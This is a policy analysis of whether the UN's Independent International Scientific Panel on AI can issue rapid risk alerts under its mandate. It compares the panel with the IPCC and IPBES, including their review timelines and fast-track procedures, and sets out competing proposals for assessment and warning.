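# Whether scientific assessment panels can issue rapid AI risk alerts

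## The UN panel on AI and what a risk alert is

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts who review published research, without running new studies, and report to governments on what it shows and how strong the evidence is. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988 and whose reports underpin the international climate negotiations. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, does similar work on the loss of nature. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that in both, governments help frame the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while the experts judge the evidence and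 write the reports. These panels take years to produce a full report.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a similar panel for artificial intelligence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel). Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their countries or employers. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Their subject changes faster than climate or biodiversity. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in two months, according to the panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The UN therefore describes the panel as a "global early-warning system" in the panel's *FAQ*. Warning of a danger within days or weeks is a different job from writing a yearly review, and whether the panel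 can do it depends first on the mandate the Assembly gave it.

### Resolution 79/325, clause by clause

The UN General Assembly set out the panel's mandate in a four-page text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. The resolution creates both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments and other interested parties discuss AI policy.

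The resolution asks the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Most of what the panel can do quickly depends on that last phrase, which lets the experts decide when a brief is necessary and on what subject, without a government having to commission one. Read strictly, "including" makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the panel takes it as permission to issue briefs "in addition to" that report and has acted on that reading. Its first brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), came out alone on 21 September 2026 and dealt with a live incident. The practice now looks settled, but a government that disliked a particular warning could still object by citing the strict reading. India's ambassador to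 the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, has already urged "strict adherence to the agreed mandate, scope, and modalities" in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026), though he did not complain about briefs.

The same clause confines the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) concludes that the panel therefore produces no original research. This does not hamper a yearly review, but it may seriously hamper an alert, because the first signs of a new AI danger are likely to appear in a company's logs or a security team's notes well before anyone writes a paper. Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June 2026 that studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, and that companies deploy the technology without waiting for them (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary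 to hear a briefing*). The Assembly did not define "research", so a company's incident report or a government laboratory's test results might count. It also allowed the panel to "consult informally with external experts", which is the only way the text gives the panel to obtain unpublished knowledge.

"Non-prescriptive" means that the panel may describe a danger but may not tell governments what to do about it. According to the UN transcript of the press conference for the first report, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not its role. Ressa added that this restraint makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The rule probably saves time, since the panel's 40 members don't have to agree on a remedy. It also makes a warning less complete, since the panel could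 not include advice such as a storm bulletin's usual instruction to stay indoors.

The preamble limits the panel to the non-military domain. In its first report, the panel took this to exclude military uses of AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies so far as these concern the military. Bengio told the Assembly that cyberattacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors remain within the panel's scope. But in the first days of an attack, investigators often do not know whether a state or a gang is behind it, so the panel could not yet be sure that the attack was within its scope.

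The panel's co-chairs present its annual report at the Global Dialogue and update the General Assembly "up to twice a year". That limit doesn't apply to publication, so the panel need not wait for the next update to publish a brief. But there is no provision for an emergency session where the co-chairs could tell governments about a sudden danger and take their questions.

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. In the first report, the panel's secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The report also lists the support staff: a coordinator, people for liaison, logistics, fundraising and communications, three editors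 from the United Nations University, and nine rapporteurs on loan from other parts of the UN. Nobody on the list has the job of watching for new dangers. In June, Bengio was asking member states to pay for more in-person meetings.

Finally, the Assembly "may" decide on the panel's continuation at the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the panel. That review falls in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so governments could reconsider the mandate with well over a year of those terms left. That prospect gives the panel some reason to hesitate before issuing a warning that embarrasses a powerful state or its companies, even if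 its members are formally independent.

The Assembly's omissions matter at least as much for speed. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments, which sets the rules of procedure. Resolution 79/325 provides for no plenary and contains no rules of procedure, so the panel writes its own working methods, and its findings need no approval from governments or the UN. Oweke's explanation for the omissions is that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text.

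### The first report

The Secretary-General held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. He proposed 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the opposition of the United States. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or with the same employer. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms.

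The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March and released its preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Its next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

The members began as strangers and had to agree on a structure. They split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and met for three days in Madrid in April and more than 60 times by video. Ressa told reporters that they wrote the text in "about a month and a half", which is less than half of the 120 days. Even so, its figures stop in May, which she said already felt like a while ago. The panel also formed a small editorial group in Madrid, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about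 the text. The group met weekly and is the closest thing to a mechanism for quick work that the panel has described.

None of this shows how fast the panel could issue a warning. An alert would not need to be as long or as broad as the preliminary report, which runs to 58 pages with its references and covers topics from crop forecasting to deepfakes. But for that report, the members had a fixed date to work towards and mostly assessed studies that others had already finished, and they would have neither advantage when preparing an alert.

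The report's disclaimer describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Bengio told the Assembly that, at the end of drafting, each member read the whole text and gave a go or a no-go. A member who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not veto the majority's view, and no one refused.

The rule therefore requires less than unanimity, but in practice the panel came close to it, because the members kept negotiating until all of them could sign. Ressa said that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This is a sound way to write a review that governments of every kind will accept, but the newest and least certain dangers, the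 ones an alert would be about, are the most likely to be left out or softened.

### Detecting, assessing, warning, responding

In this report, a risk alert is a short public warning, issued within days or weeks, that a specific danger is present or near. Unlike an assessment, it is issued before the full evidence is in. Policymakers need evidence to act well, but by the time they have it, the moment to act may have passed. The panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", and it is why alerts are attractive. An alert gives policymakers more time to act, but with less certainty.

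A thematic brief need not be an alert. One example is the panel's brief on how countries can build up their AI skills and infrastructure, which the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed on 20 November 2026 as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It contains no urgent warning and would have been as useful a month later. Most of the subjects the panel proposed in July for thematic briefs, such as AI and the environment or AI in the courts, are not urgent either.

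Early warning involves at least four activities, though people often speak of it as one. In a tsunami warning, seismographs and sea-level gauges detect an earthquake and a disturbance in the water, duty scientists assess whether a dangerous wave is coming, a warning centre issues a bulletin, and local authorities clear the beaches. Different people can do each job, and people can drown if any one of them fails, for example if the bulletin is accurate but nobody on the coast acts on it.

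Of the four functions (detection, assessment, warning and response), the Assembly clearly gave the UN panel only assessment. The resolution gives the panel no power to detect risks by inspecting companies, demanding data or receiving incident reports, so it works from what others have found. Response belongs to governments, and even the Global Dialogue, where they discuss the panel's findings, cannot regulate or enforce anything. The word "warning" does not appear in the panel's terms of reference, but the panel may publish a brief on any non-military AI subject whenever it thinks one necessary, and that brief can be a warning.

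An alert also needs a trigger, an event or threshold that starts the work, and the panel has only its own judgement. In June the European Union asked the co-chairs what mechanisms they were considering for "interim advisories or rapid-response assessments" between annual reports. Ressa listed possible subjects, including child safety, space and financial markets, and Bengio explained why evidence lags behind deployment. Neither described a procedure for urgent cases. This discretion gives the panel flexibility, but it also means that the panel is not obliged to look at any incident and can be accused of picking targets whenever it does.

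Another question is how much evidence the panel needs to publish an alert. The resolution calls for "scientific credibility and rigour" in all the panel's work and sets no separate standard for urgent cases. In Oweke's reading, briefs get a lighter scientific review than the annual report, but the text does not specify how much lighter. The preliminary report shows why the standard matters. The panel lists the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, because although studies show that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack would take, the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. A review can reasonably stop there, but the writer of an alert would have to decide whether the evidence of lowered expertise is enough to publish on.

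An alert also needs someone with the authority to publish it. The panel is unusually well placed here, since neither governments nor the UN secretariat can hold up its text. But the resolution does not say whether the co-chairs or a working group may issue a warning on their own, or whether the full panel of 40 must approve it first. The answer could change the timing by weeks.

The last requirement is a recipient who can act. The resolution names the Global Dialogue as the audience for the annual report and the General Assembly as the audience for the updates, but it names no audience for a brief. The panel can put a warning on its website and send it to every government at once, but no minister, regulator or company is required to reply.

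## Three views on whether the panel should issue alerts

The General Assembly left the UN panel free to publish a warning but gave it no procedure for doing so. People who have worked on the panel's design disagree about whether it should use that freedom. Some think it can warn governments as it stands, some would leave that to other bodies, and some want the panel to have a separate, faster procedure for warnings. Few of them have written specifically about alerts. Most of the relevant texts date from 2024 and 2025, when the question was how to set up the panel, so one has to infer views on alerts from passages about reports, briefs and approval.

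### The panel can warn as it stands

The UN states this view most plainly. It calls the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI an "early-warning system and evidence engine" in the panel's FAQ, and promises that policymakers will be able to anticipate risks "rather than react after the fact". The panel can choose the subjects of its briefs and publish them without approval from governments or the UN, which supports the claim.

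Supporters of the present design can also point to the FAQ, where the UN stresses that every member state gets the panel's assessments at the same time, whatever its level of technology. Simultaneous access matters more for an alert than for a yearly review. A company that discovers a danger in its model may tell its home government first, and a national testing institute may tell its allies first, so a country with neither could be the last to know. Ressa made a related point in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General* on 1 July 2026. She said that careful, hedged warnings now lose out to louder messages, and she hopes that giving every government the same evidence at once will keep such warnings from being drowned out.

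At the same briefing, Bengio warned, without making a recommendation, that AI systems might do more and more of the research on their own successors, sharply speeding up progress. He said that he was agnostic about how soon this might happen, that it was plausible, and that his role was "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". On this view, scientists can warn of a danger without claiming that it is likely and without breaking the rule against prescribing policy.

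"Early warning" is a looser term than "alert", however. A yearly report that points out a trend two years before it does harm is also an early warning. In its FAQ, the UN says the panel will keep up with AI through "regular" assessments and mentions no period of days or weeks. Anyone who thinks the panel can issue alerts is making a stronger claim, that 40 people with other jobs can publish something sound about a specific danger while it is still unfolding.

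The drafting history gives this view mixed support. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, according to Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025). The negotiators started from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (28 February 2025), a list of points from the first consultations. The panel would scan the horizon and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", and could issue "specialized briefs" whenever it thought them necessary. According to the paper, these points were not necessarily proposals for the wording of the resolution.

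The first full text, the "zero draft" of 19 March, left out the early warnings. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents businesses, reprinted that draft with its comments. Under this draft, the panel would produce "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field", and its working groups would write "technical briefs". A committee of twenty experts would oversee everything the panel published, and a second committee of forty would contribute. ICC welcomed the small committee because it could move quickly enough to keep up with the technology. It also asked for a clear statement that the panel does no new research, and the next draft included the phrase "existing research".

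That draft came out on 15 May. The negotiators still wanted "timely and responsive" assessments and now also let the panel produce thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. They added a Plenary on AI, a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. Three weeks later, in the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, they removed the words "timely and responsive" and required the annual report to be "non-prescriptive". They also removed the Plenary and added the principles of scientific credibility and rigour, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The third revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference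 and Modalities* (2025) of 24 June, restored the panel's working groups and its right to consult outside experts. The negotiators did not restore any wording about speed in that revision or in the United Nations draft of 17 July, and in August the Assembly adopted the clause on briefs much as it had stood since early June.

A sceptic can say that governments considered giving the panel an early-warning role, and then a duty to be timely, and kept neither. A supporter can answer that the panel kept some freedom to issue briefs through every round of negotiation. The revision that deleted "timely" also deleted the one body through which governments might have pressured the panel over a brief. The negotiators gave no reasons in the drafts for either change.

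### Assessment and warning should be separate jobs

No author seems to have argued outright that the panel should leave alerts to others, but several have made parts of the argument. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief. Their model is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), founded by the General Assembly in 1955. Its experts evaluate radiation exposures and risks, and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the results to shape safety standards. Velasco and colleagues think this division of labour has kept UNSCEAR trusted for nearly seven decades, and conclude that separating assessment from regulation "consistently enhances credibility" because it shields the experts from political pressure.

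This conclusion does not rule out alerts, however, because an alert is not a regulation. Velasco and colleagues also want quicker work on AI. They suggest that "modular, targeted evaluations" could complement the panel's full reviews, and concede that UNSCEAR can be slow to respond to new issues. Their contribution to the case for separation is the idea that experts keep their authority by doing one job and leaving its consequences to others.

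Oweke writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES allow extensive review of drafts, so their final reports stand up to scrutiny, while the UN panel's briefs get less review. He also warns that bodies which fail to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy "lose authority and wither", and that no equivalent institution could take this panel's place. He doesn't conclude that the panel should avoid briefs, which he describes as a way to inform the public between annual reports. But his premises can support a case against alerts. An alert would be among the panel's least reviewed products and quite possibly its most widely read. If it were wrong, governments would have a reason to doubt the annual report too, and those that already disliked the report would have an excuse to ignore it.

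The panel may not have much credibility to spare yet. A critique in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that the panel named its donors in July without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. The critic doesn't take this as evidence of capture, but argues that climate scientists had to earn trust through transparency and that the AI panel must do the same. Governments can reject even thorough work. Velasco and colleagues recall an international assessment of agricultural science that involved over 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected its final report, which criticized industrial farming. Governments could more easily reject a brief that a few dozen people wrote in a hurry.

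Another argument for separation starts from Bengio's remarks in July, when a reporter asked whether the panel was too limited without the power to recommend. Bengio answered that truth and preferences differ in kind and that, when they mix, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised a "clean separation" between the scientific and policy parts. But a decision to raise an alarm already involves a preference. Suppose the experts put the probability that a danger is real at *p*. A timely warning would prevent harm worth *H* if the danger is real, and a false alarm would do harm worth *C* through needless precautions and lost trust. Warning is then worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *C*,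 the experts should warn once *p* exceeds one in ten. If *H* and *C* are equal, they should warn once *p* exceeds one in two.

Scientists can estimate *p*, but the sizes of *H* and *C* depend on what people value and on who bears them. The panel would therefore be making a policy decision whenever it issued an alert, even one without advice. The same is true, to a lesser degree, when it chooses what to put in its annual report. Bengio does not reach this conclusion, and he evidently thinks scientists may issue warnings. A supporter of separation would say that he draws the line between science and policy in the wrong place.

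Another body would then have to issue the alerts. Fournier-Tombs's article in The Global Observatory suggests candidates, although it is about tracking national risks each year, not about alerts. It compares how the UN monitors risks in other fields. For food insecurity, the UN assesses vulnerable countries on a five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention. For epidemics, national authorities gather the data and report to the World Health Organization. For AI, she proposes that an outside observatory could monitor risk country by country and pass its results to the panel, and she names two that might expand to do this, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and at UNESCO. A supporter of separation could propose giving such an observatory a threshold and the authority to publish an alert when a measure crosses it. The panel would assess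 the episode afterwards.

### The panel should have a separate fast track

Supporters of a fast track accept that hurried work could damage the panel's reputation. To limit the damage, they would give short, urgent reports their own authors and approval rule, and make them easy to tell apart from the annual report.

The idea that the panel should report on new risks as they emerge predates the panel itself. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), published in September 2024 by a temporary expert group advising the UN Secretary-General, recommended creating a panel that would write an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could help with the UN's development goals, and "ad hoc reports on emerging issues", in particular on new risks. It did not specify how quickly an ad hoc report should appear or who should approve it. Governments would voluntarily share incidents that had stretched or exceeded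 what their agencies could handle, but they would do so at a twice-yearly policy dialogue, not through the panel. Negotiators later dropped incident sharing, and the drafts of June and July 2025 do not list it among the Global Dialogue's subjects.

Others wanted the panel to respond faster. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, asked in *Submission to the United Nations* for "rapid response briefings (as needed)" in addition to annual reports and in-depth studies every one or two years. Their examples of an urgent development were a breakthrough in general AI, a misinformation crisis and a major shift in regulation, so the briefings would not be limited to dangers. They thought flexible working groups and a small secretariat would make the panel quick, and they wanted a scientific advisory board to provide peer review. But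 they also wanted the panel to recommend policies and settle disputes over matters such as algorithmic discrimination, which would have made it a very different body from the one the Assembly created.

Morse, Trager and Lall give the most detailed design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, an April 2025 white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative that responds to the zero draft. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states to represent governments. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people without current ties to government or industry would draft the annual report. Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside specialists, would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for sustainable development.

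The working groups would handle urgent work. The council or the committee could request an ad hoc report, but the chair of the working group would decide whether to write one. The group would collect and summarise the evidence, agree on a text by consensus, and immediately publish it as a preliminary draft. The expert committee would then approve working-group reports by a two-thirds majority (ten to fourteen people, depending on its size), and the group would release a final version after consulting it. Governments would have no vote at either stage. Morse and colleagues set no deadline, except that an ad hoc report should take less time than the groups' usual six-month cycle. The groups would meet every two weeks, so an alert within days would need extra meetings.

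The annual report would go through a slower process, in which the expert committee agrees on a draft and the council of states approves it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the wording would take the votes of 27 of the 40 states. Governments would thus have influence over the report they are supposed to act on, but not over the quick drafts. Morse and colleagues would also have the groups set out every credible position on a question, so that members don't have to settle disputes before publishing. Each group could include up to three people with ties to industry, to give it access to the most recent information.

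In this design, the label "preliminary draft" shows readers that only one group of specialists stands behind the text, which should limit the harm to the whole panel if the text is wrong. A supporter of separation would doubt that ministers and journalists pay much attention to such labels. The Assembly adopted neither the council of states nor the fixed working groups. The panel could still copy the fast part of the design, because it is free to set up working groups and writes its own methods. But its 40 members would first have to let a group of them publish without the rest.

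Another version gives the quicker work to a different organisation. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body can meet all the demands on an assessment of AI. The paper was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and drew on an expert workshop in July 2024. Including more countries wins an assessment more political support but slows it down. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes it rigorous but leaves out the companies' newest, unpublished data. A broad scope interests more governments but gives them more to disagree about.

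Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce one on a cycle of several years and involve governments deeply, as the IPCC does. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of the most advanced AI systems. It would continue a report that the British government commissioned in 2023 and Bengio led. The OECD, the network of national AI safety institutes or the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, could host it. The two reports would share advisers and feed into each other, but neither would have to wait for the other. Pouget and colleagues advised against letting the UN run both, because the political process might slow the scientific one and compromise its independence.

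Pouget and colleagues also warned against a third arrangement, a purely scientist-led process under the UN. They thought it could dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving all member states. But they allowed that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible. A year later the General Assembly created something close to the arrangement they had warned against. Their quicker report was yearly, so it is not a model for an alert, but their reasons for dividing the work apply at least as strongly to a text that has to come out within days.

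### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with why assessments take so long. Supporters of separation think that careful review is slow, and that a panel that skips it is no longer producing assessments. The other two camps suspect that breadth and procedure cause most of the delay, so a short text on one danger could come out quickly and still be sound. The records of the IPCC and IPBES should show which steps take up the time.

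People divide along different lines over government approval. The Assembly worked without it, Morse and colleagues would keep it for the annual report, and Pouget and colleagues would build the UN's whole process around it, because officials who have helped to write a text are more likely to accept it. They disagree about whether a warning's independence makes up for any weight it loses by not having government approval.

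Precedent also affects the case for separation, which is weaker if a similar panel has issued an urgent finding and kept its reputation, and stronger if such panels have always left urgent work to others. For AI, the precedent is the September brief on a live incident. Supporters of the present design will look at how quickly it appeared, supporters of separation at how well its content holds up, and supporters of a fast track at how the members approved it.

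The camps also differ on how many experts should have to endorse an alert. Morse and colleagues think that 15 to 20 specialists could agree on a preliminary draft if they could set out rival positions side by side. The panel now involves all 40 members, at least for the annual report. A supporter of separation would ask whether a group of any size can responsibly agree on evidence that is a few days old.

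Finally, a panel can only warn of dangers it has heard about, and companies hold much of the newest evidence. Pouget and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries to collect, filter and anonymise the companies' data. Morse and colleagues would rely on the industry specialists in the working groups and on a regular council with companies, while Fournier-Tombs would rely on observatories. The current panel uses informal consultation. All of these writers say less about what should happen after a warning. Dignum and colleagues come closest to addressing this. They ask governments to set up task forces to carry out the panel's recommendations, but the Assembly does not allow the panel to make any.

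## How long IPCC and IPBES reports take, and why

Supporters of a fast track suspect that breadth and procedure slow assessments down more than careful science does. The IPCC's special reports offer a way to check, because each covers a single issue chosen by member governments and is much shorter than the main reports, which come out every five to seven years. The special report on 1.5°C of warming took two and a half years, although it was planned at no more than 225 pages. The physical science volume of the IPCC's latest main report has more than 1,500 pages, according to *Reports*, Livingston's book chapter on how the IPCC produces its texts.

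### From request to approval

The IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013) require nearly the same steps for a special report as for a main one. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it. The IPCC accepted in April 2016 (Carbon Brief, *In-depth Q&A*).

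Before writing of an IPCC report can start, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the plenary has to approve the outline, schedule and budget. According to *Global warming of 1.5°C*, a presentation by IPCC vice-chair Thelma Krug, governments, observer organisations and the bureaux (the elected scientists who run the IPCC's working groups) nominated 589 experts for that report's four-day scoping meeting in August 2016. The bureaux picked 86, about half of them from developing countries and economies in transition. The plenary approved the outline in Bangkok that October, according to the IPCC's page on the report.

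Governments negotiate report outlines in detail. *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting* (Merner and Dahl, 2024) describes how delegates in Sofia spent several days on the outline of a report on cities, with late-night sessions on how to treat tipping points and failed adaptation. Merner and Dahl attended for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. They were most alarmed that some countries tried, unsuccessfully, to add a government review halfway through one report that would in effect have decided whether the scientists could continue.

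The bureaux ask for author nominations only after the outline is settled. For the 1.5°C report, the call was open for six weeks, and the bureaux chose the team at the end of January 2017. They had to balance scientific views, regions, gender and experience of the IPCC. The team of 91 had 74 coordinating or lead authors (IPCC, 2018) and 17 review editors, who make sure that the authors deal with review comments. Authors volunteer their time.

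The draft then goes through three rounds of review. In the first, experts comment on the whole report. Reviewers nominate themselves, and the IPCC accepts those with relevant expertise, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains. The authors then revise the report and draft a Summary for Policymakers, and experts and governments review both in the second round. In the third, only governments send written comments on the revised summary. Delegates then meet to approve the summary line by line and accept the full report without discussing each line.

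The table shows how long each stage of the 1.5°C report took. The dates between March 2017 and July 2018 come from Krug's plan, which scheduled the approval session for the last week of September 2018. Governments met one week later, from 1 to 6 October, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2018), so the plan was probably close to what happened.

| Stage of the 1.5°C report | Dates | Weeks |
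|---|---|---|
| Scoping and approval of the outline | 13 April to 20 October 2016 | 27 |
| Choosing authors, up to their first meeting | 20 October 2016 to 6 March 2017 | 20 |
| First draft | 6 March to 30 July 2017 | 21 |
| Expert review | 31 July to 24 September 2017 | 8 |
| Second draft | 25 September 2017 to 4 January 2018 | 15 |
| Review by governments and experts | 5 January to 25 February 2018 | 7 |
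| Final draft | 26 February to 3 June 2018 | 14 |
| Government review of the summary | 4 June to 29 July 2018 | 8 |
| Preparation for the approval session, and the session | 30 July to 6 October 2018 | 10 |

The IPCC also keeps its drafts confidential until governments accept the report, and reviewers may not distribute, quote or cite them. If scientists writing the first draft of the 1.5°C report had discovered an urgent danger, this rule would have kept them from publishing it in the IPCC's name for another 14 months. Drafts do leak, and the IPCC (2019) acknowledged in a press notice that news articles had appeared after it circulated a draft of its report on the ocean. But a government can dismiss a leaked draft far more easily than a text that its own delegates have approved.

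### The 22-week floor

Under the rules, expert review should normally last eight weeks and may not last less than six. The joint review by governments and experts and the governments' review of the summary must each last at least eight weeks. These minimums add up to 22 weeks, or about five months, during which the authors mostly wait for comments.

Drafting adds to the review time. If the IPCC already had its authors, needed only four weeks for each of the three drafts, and opened the approval session the day after the last comment arrived, the report would still take 34 weeks. The UN panel took 120 days, or about 17 weeks, to produce its first report, which is five weeks less than the IPCC's minimum for review alone.

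All of these minimums apply "except to the extent decided by the Panel", meaning the plenary of 195 governments. The plenary decides by consensus and has to meet to do so. It met in April 2016, October 2016 and March 2017, and more recently in January 2024, July 2024, February 2025 and October 2025, with gaps of five to eight months within each period. It can meet more often, as it did in August and September 2019, when it had two reports to approve. Still, cutting all three reviews to two weeks each would save 16 weeks, which is less than a five-month wait for permission.

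The clause is more useful for a report that governments are already planning, because they can set shorter reviews when they approve the schedule. This may have happened with the 1.5°C report, whose second review was four days short of eight weeks. Governments could also agree in advance on shorter reviews for urgent reports, to avoid waiting for a session, but the 2013 rules don't provide for this.

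In practice the IPCC gives reviewers about eight weeks in every round. The two later reviews of the ocean report each lasted eight weeks, as did the first two reviews of the report on cities, in 2025 and 2026. Eight weeks is the minimum for the later rounds, so only the expert review could be shortened, and cutting it to six weeks would save only two weeks.

### Four special reports

According to IISD's *43rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-43)* (2016), governments agreed in April 2016 to produce three special reports, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the ocean and the frozen parts of the planet, and chose cities as the subject of another in the following cycle. The four reports therefore have the same starting date.

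| Special report | Governments decided on it | Governments approved it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C of warming | April 2016 | 6 October 2018 | 30 |
| Land | April 2016 | August 2019 | 40 |
| Ocean and ice | April 2016 | 24 September 2019 | 41 |
| Cities | April 2016, for the next cycle | Due March 2027 | 131 |

The approval session for the land report ran from 2 to 7 August 2019 (IISD, 2019). The date for the ocean report is from the IPCC's *Choices made now are critical for the future of our ocean* (2019).

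The figure for cities overstates the time needed to write a report, because most of it was spent waiting for work to begin. The IPCC finished its sixth cycle in March 2023, elected new leaders that July and scoped the cities report in early 2024, according to the IPCC's *Third Lead Author Meeting* (2026). Governments agreed on the outline at the session that ended on 2 August 2024. Counted from approval of the outline, which is a fairer comparison, the 1.5°C report took 24 months, the land report took 29 and the cities report should take 31. The plenary approved the land outline in March 2017, according to an IPCC leaflet (2019). Even excluding the waiting and scoping, none of these special reports was ready in less than two years.

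The workload explains part of this. The land report's 107 authors and review editors assessed over 7,000 publications and received 28,275 comments. The ocean report had similar figures, with 104 authors and editors, 6,981 publications and 31,176 comments from 80 countries (IPCC, 2019). The 1.5°C report had a smaller team and drew more comments than either, 42,001, but governments approved it ten months before the land report. They had asked for it to be ready in 2018, in time for their climate conference that December. So the time these reports take seems to depend on the deadline governments set as well as on the amount of work, which gives some reason to think a panel could work faster.

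The process has not become lighter since. In May 2026, the IPCC reported that 1,365 reviewers had sent more than 32,000 comments on the first draft of the cities report, compared with 12,895 comments on the first draft of the 1.5°C report.

### IPBES and its fast track

IPBES modelled its procedures on the IPCC's, and most of its assessments take three years, according to its guide for authors. The two bodies' procedures differ mainly at the beginning and the end. At the beginning of the IPBES process, two small groups sift the requests for new assessments. These are the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the science, and the Bureau, which oversees the administration. The plenary then decides which subjects to scope in detail. At the end, the authors must hand in the final draft 12 weeks before the plenary session to allow time for editing and for translating the summary into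 the six official UN languages. During those weeks, the authors also check the translations, and governments comment on the final draft.

The comparable minimum for IPBES is 26 weeks: six for expert review, eight for review by governments and experts, and 12 between the final draft and the plenary.

The same guide helps explain why the rest takes so long. IPBES expects a lead author to give 15% of their time, a coordinating lead author 20%, and a co-chair 25 to 30%. Over three years, a lead author's share comes to about five and a half months of full-time work. For much of an assessment, then, its authors are doing their ordinary jobs. The UN panel's members also have other jobs, but an alert would need people who can put their other work aside at once.

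IPBES also has a fast-track procedure for assessments of a single theme or method. Under the procedures that the plenary adopted at its third session, a small team does an initial scoping of the subject instead of a full scoping exercise with its own workshop. The authors write the first drafts of the report and its summary together, and governments and experts review both in a single round. The authors then go straight to the final draft, which saves one draft and one review compared with the standard procedure.

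The fast track keeps the other steps of the standard procedure. The plenary must approve the subject at the start, governments and others nominate authors, translators prepare the summary in six languages, governments review the final draft, and the plenary approves the summary line by line. The plenary may also require a fuller review for a complex subject or refuse the fast track, in which case the subject can go through the standard procedure.

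Unlike the IPCC, IPBES lets its Bureau and Expert Panel shorten a review without waiting for governments to meet, and its procedures give six weeks as an example for a fast-track assessment. If the 12 weeks for editing and translation still apply, the minimum time falls from 26 weeks to 18, which is still more than four months. The process also still begins and ends with a plenary session. The procedures allow extraordinary sessions, so governments could in principle launch a fast-track assessment without waiting for the next ordinary one.

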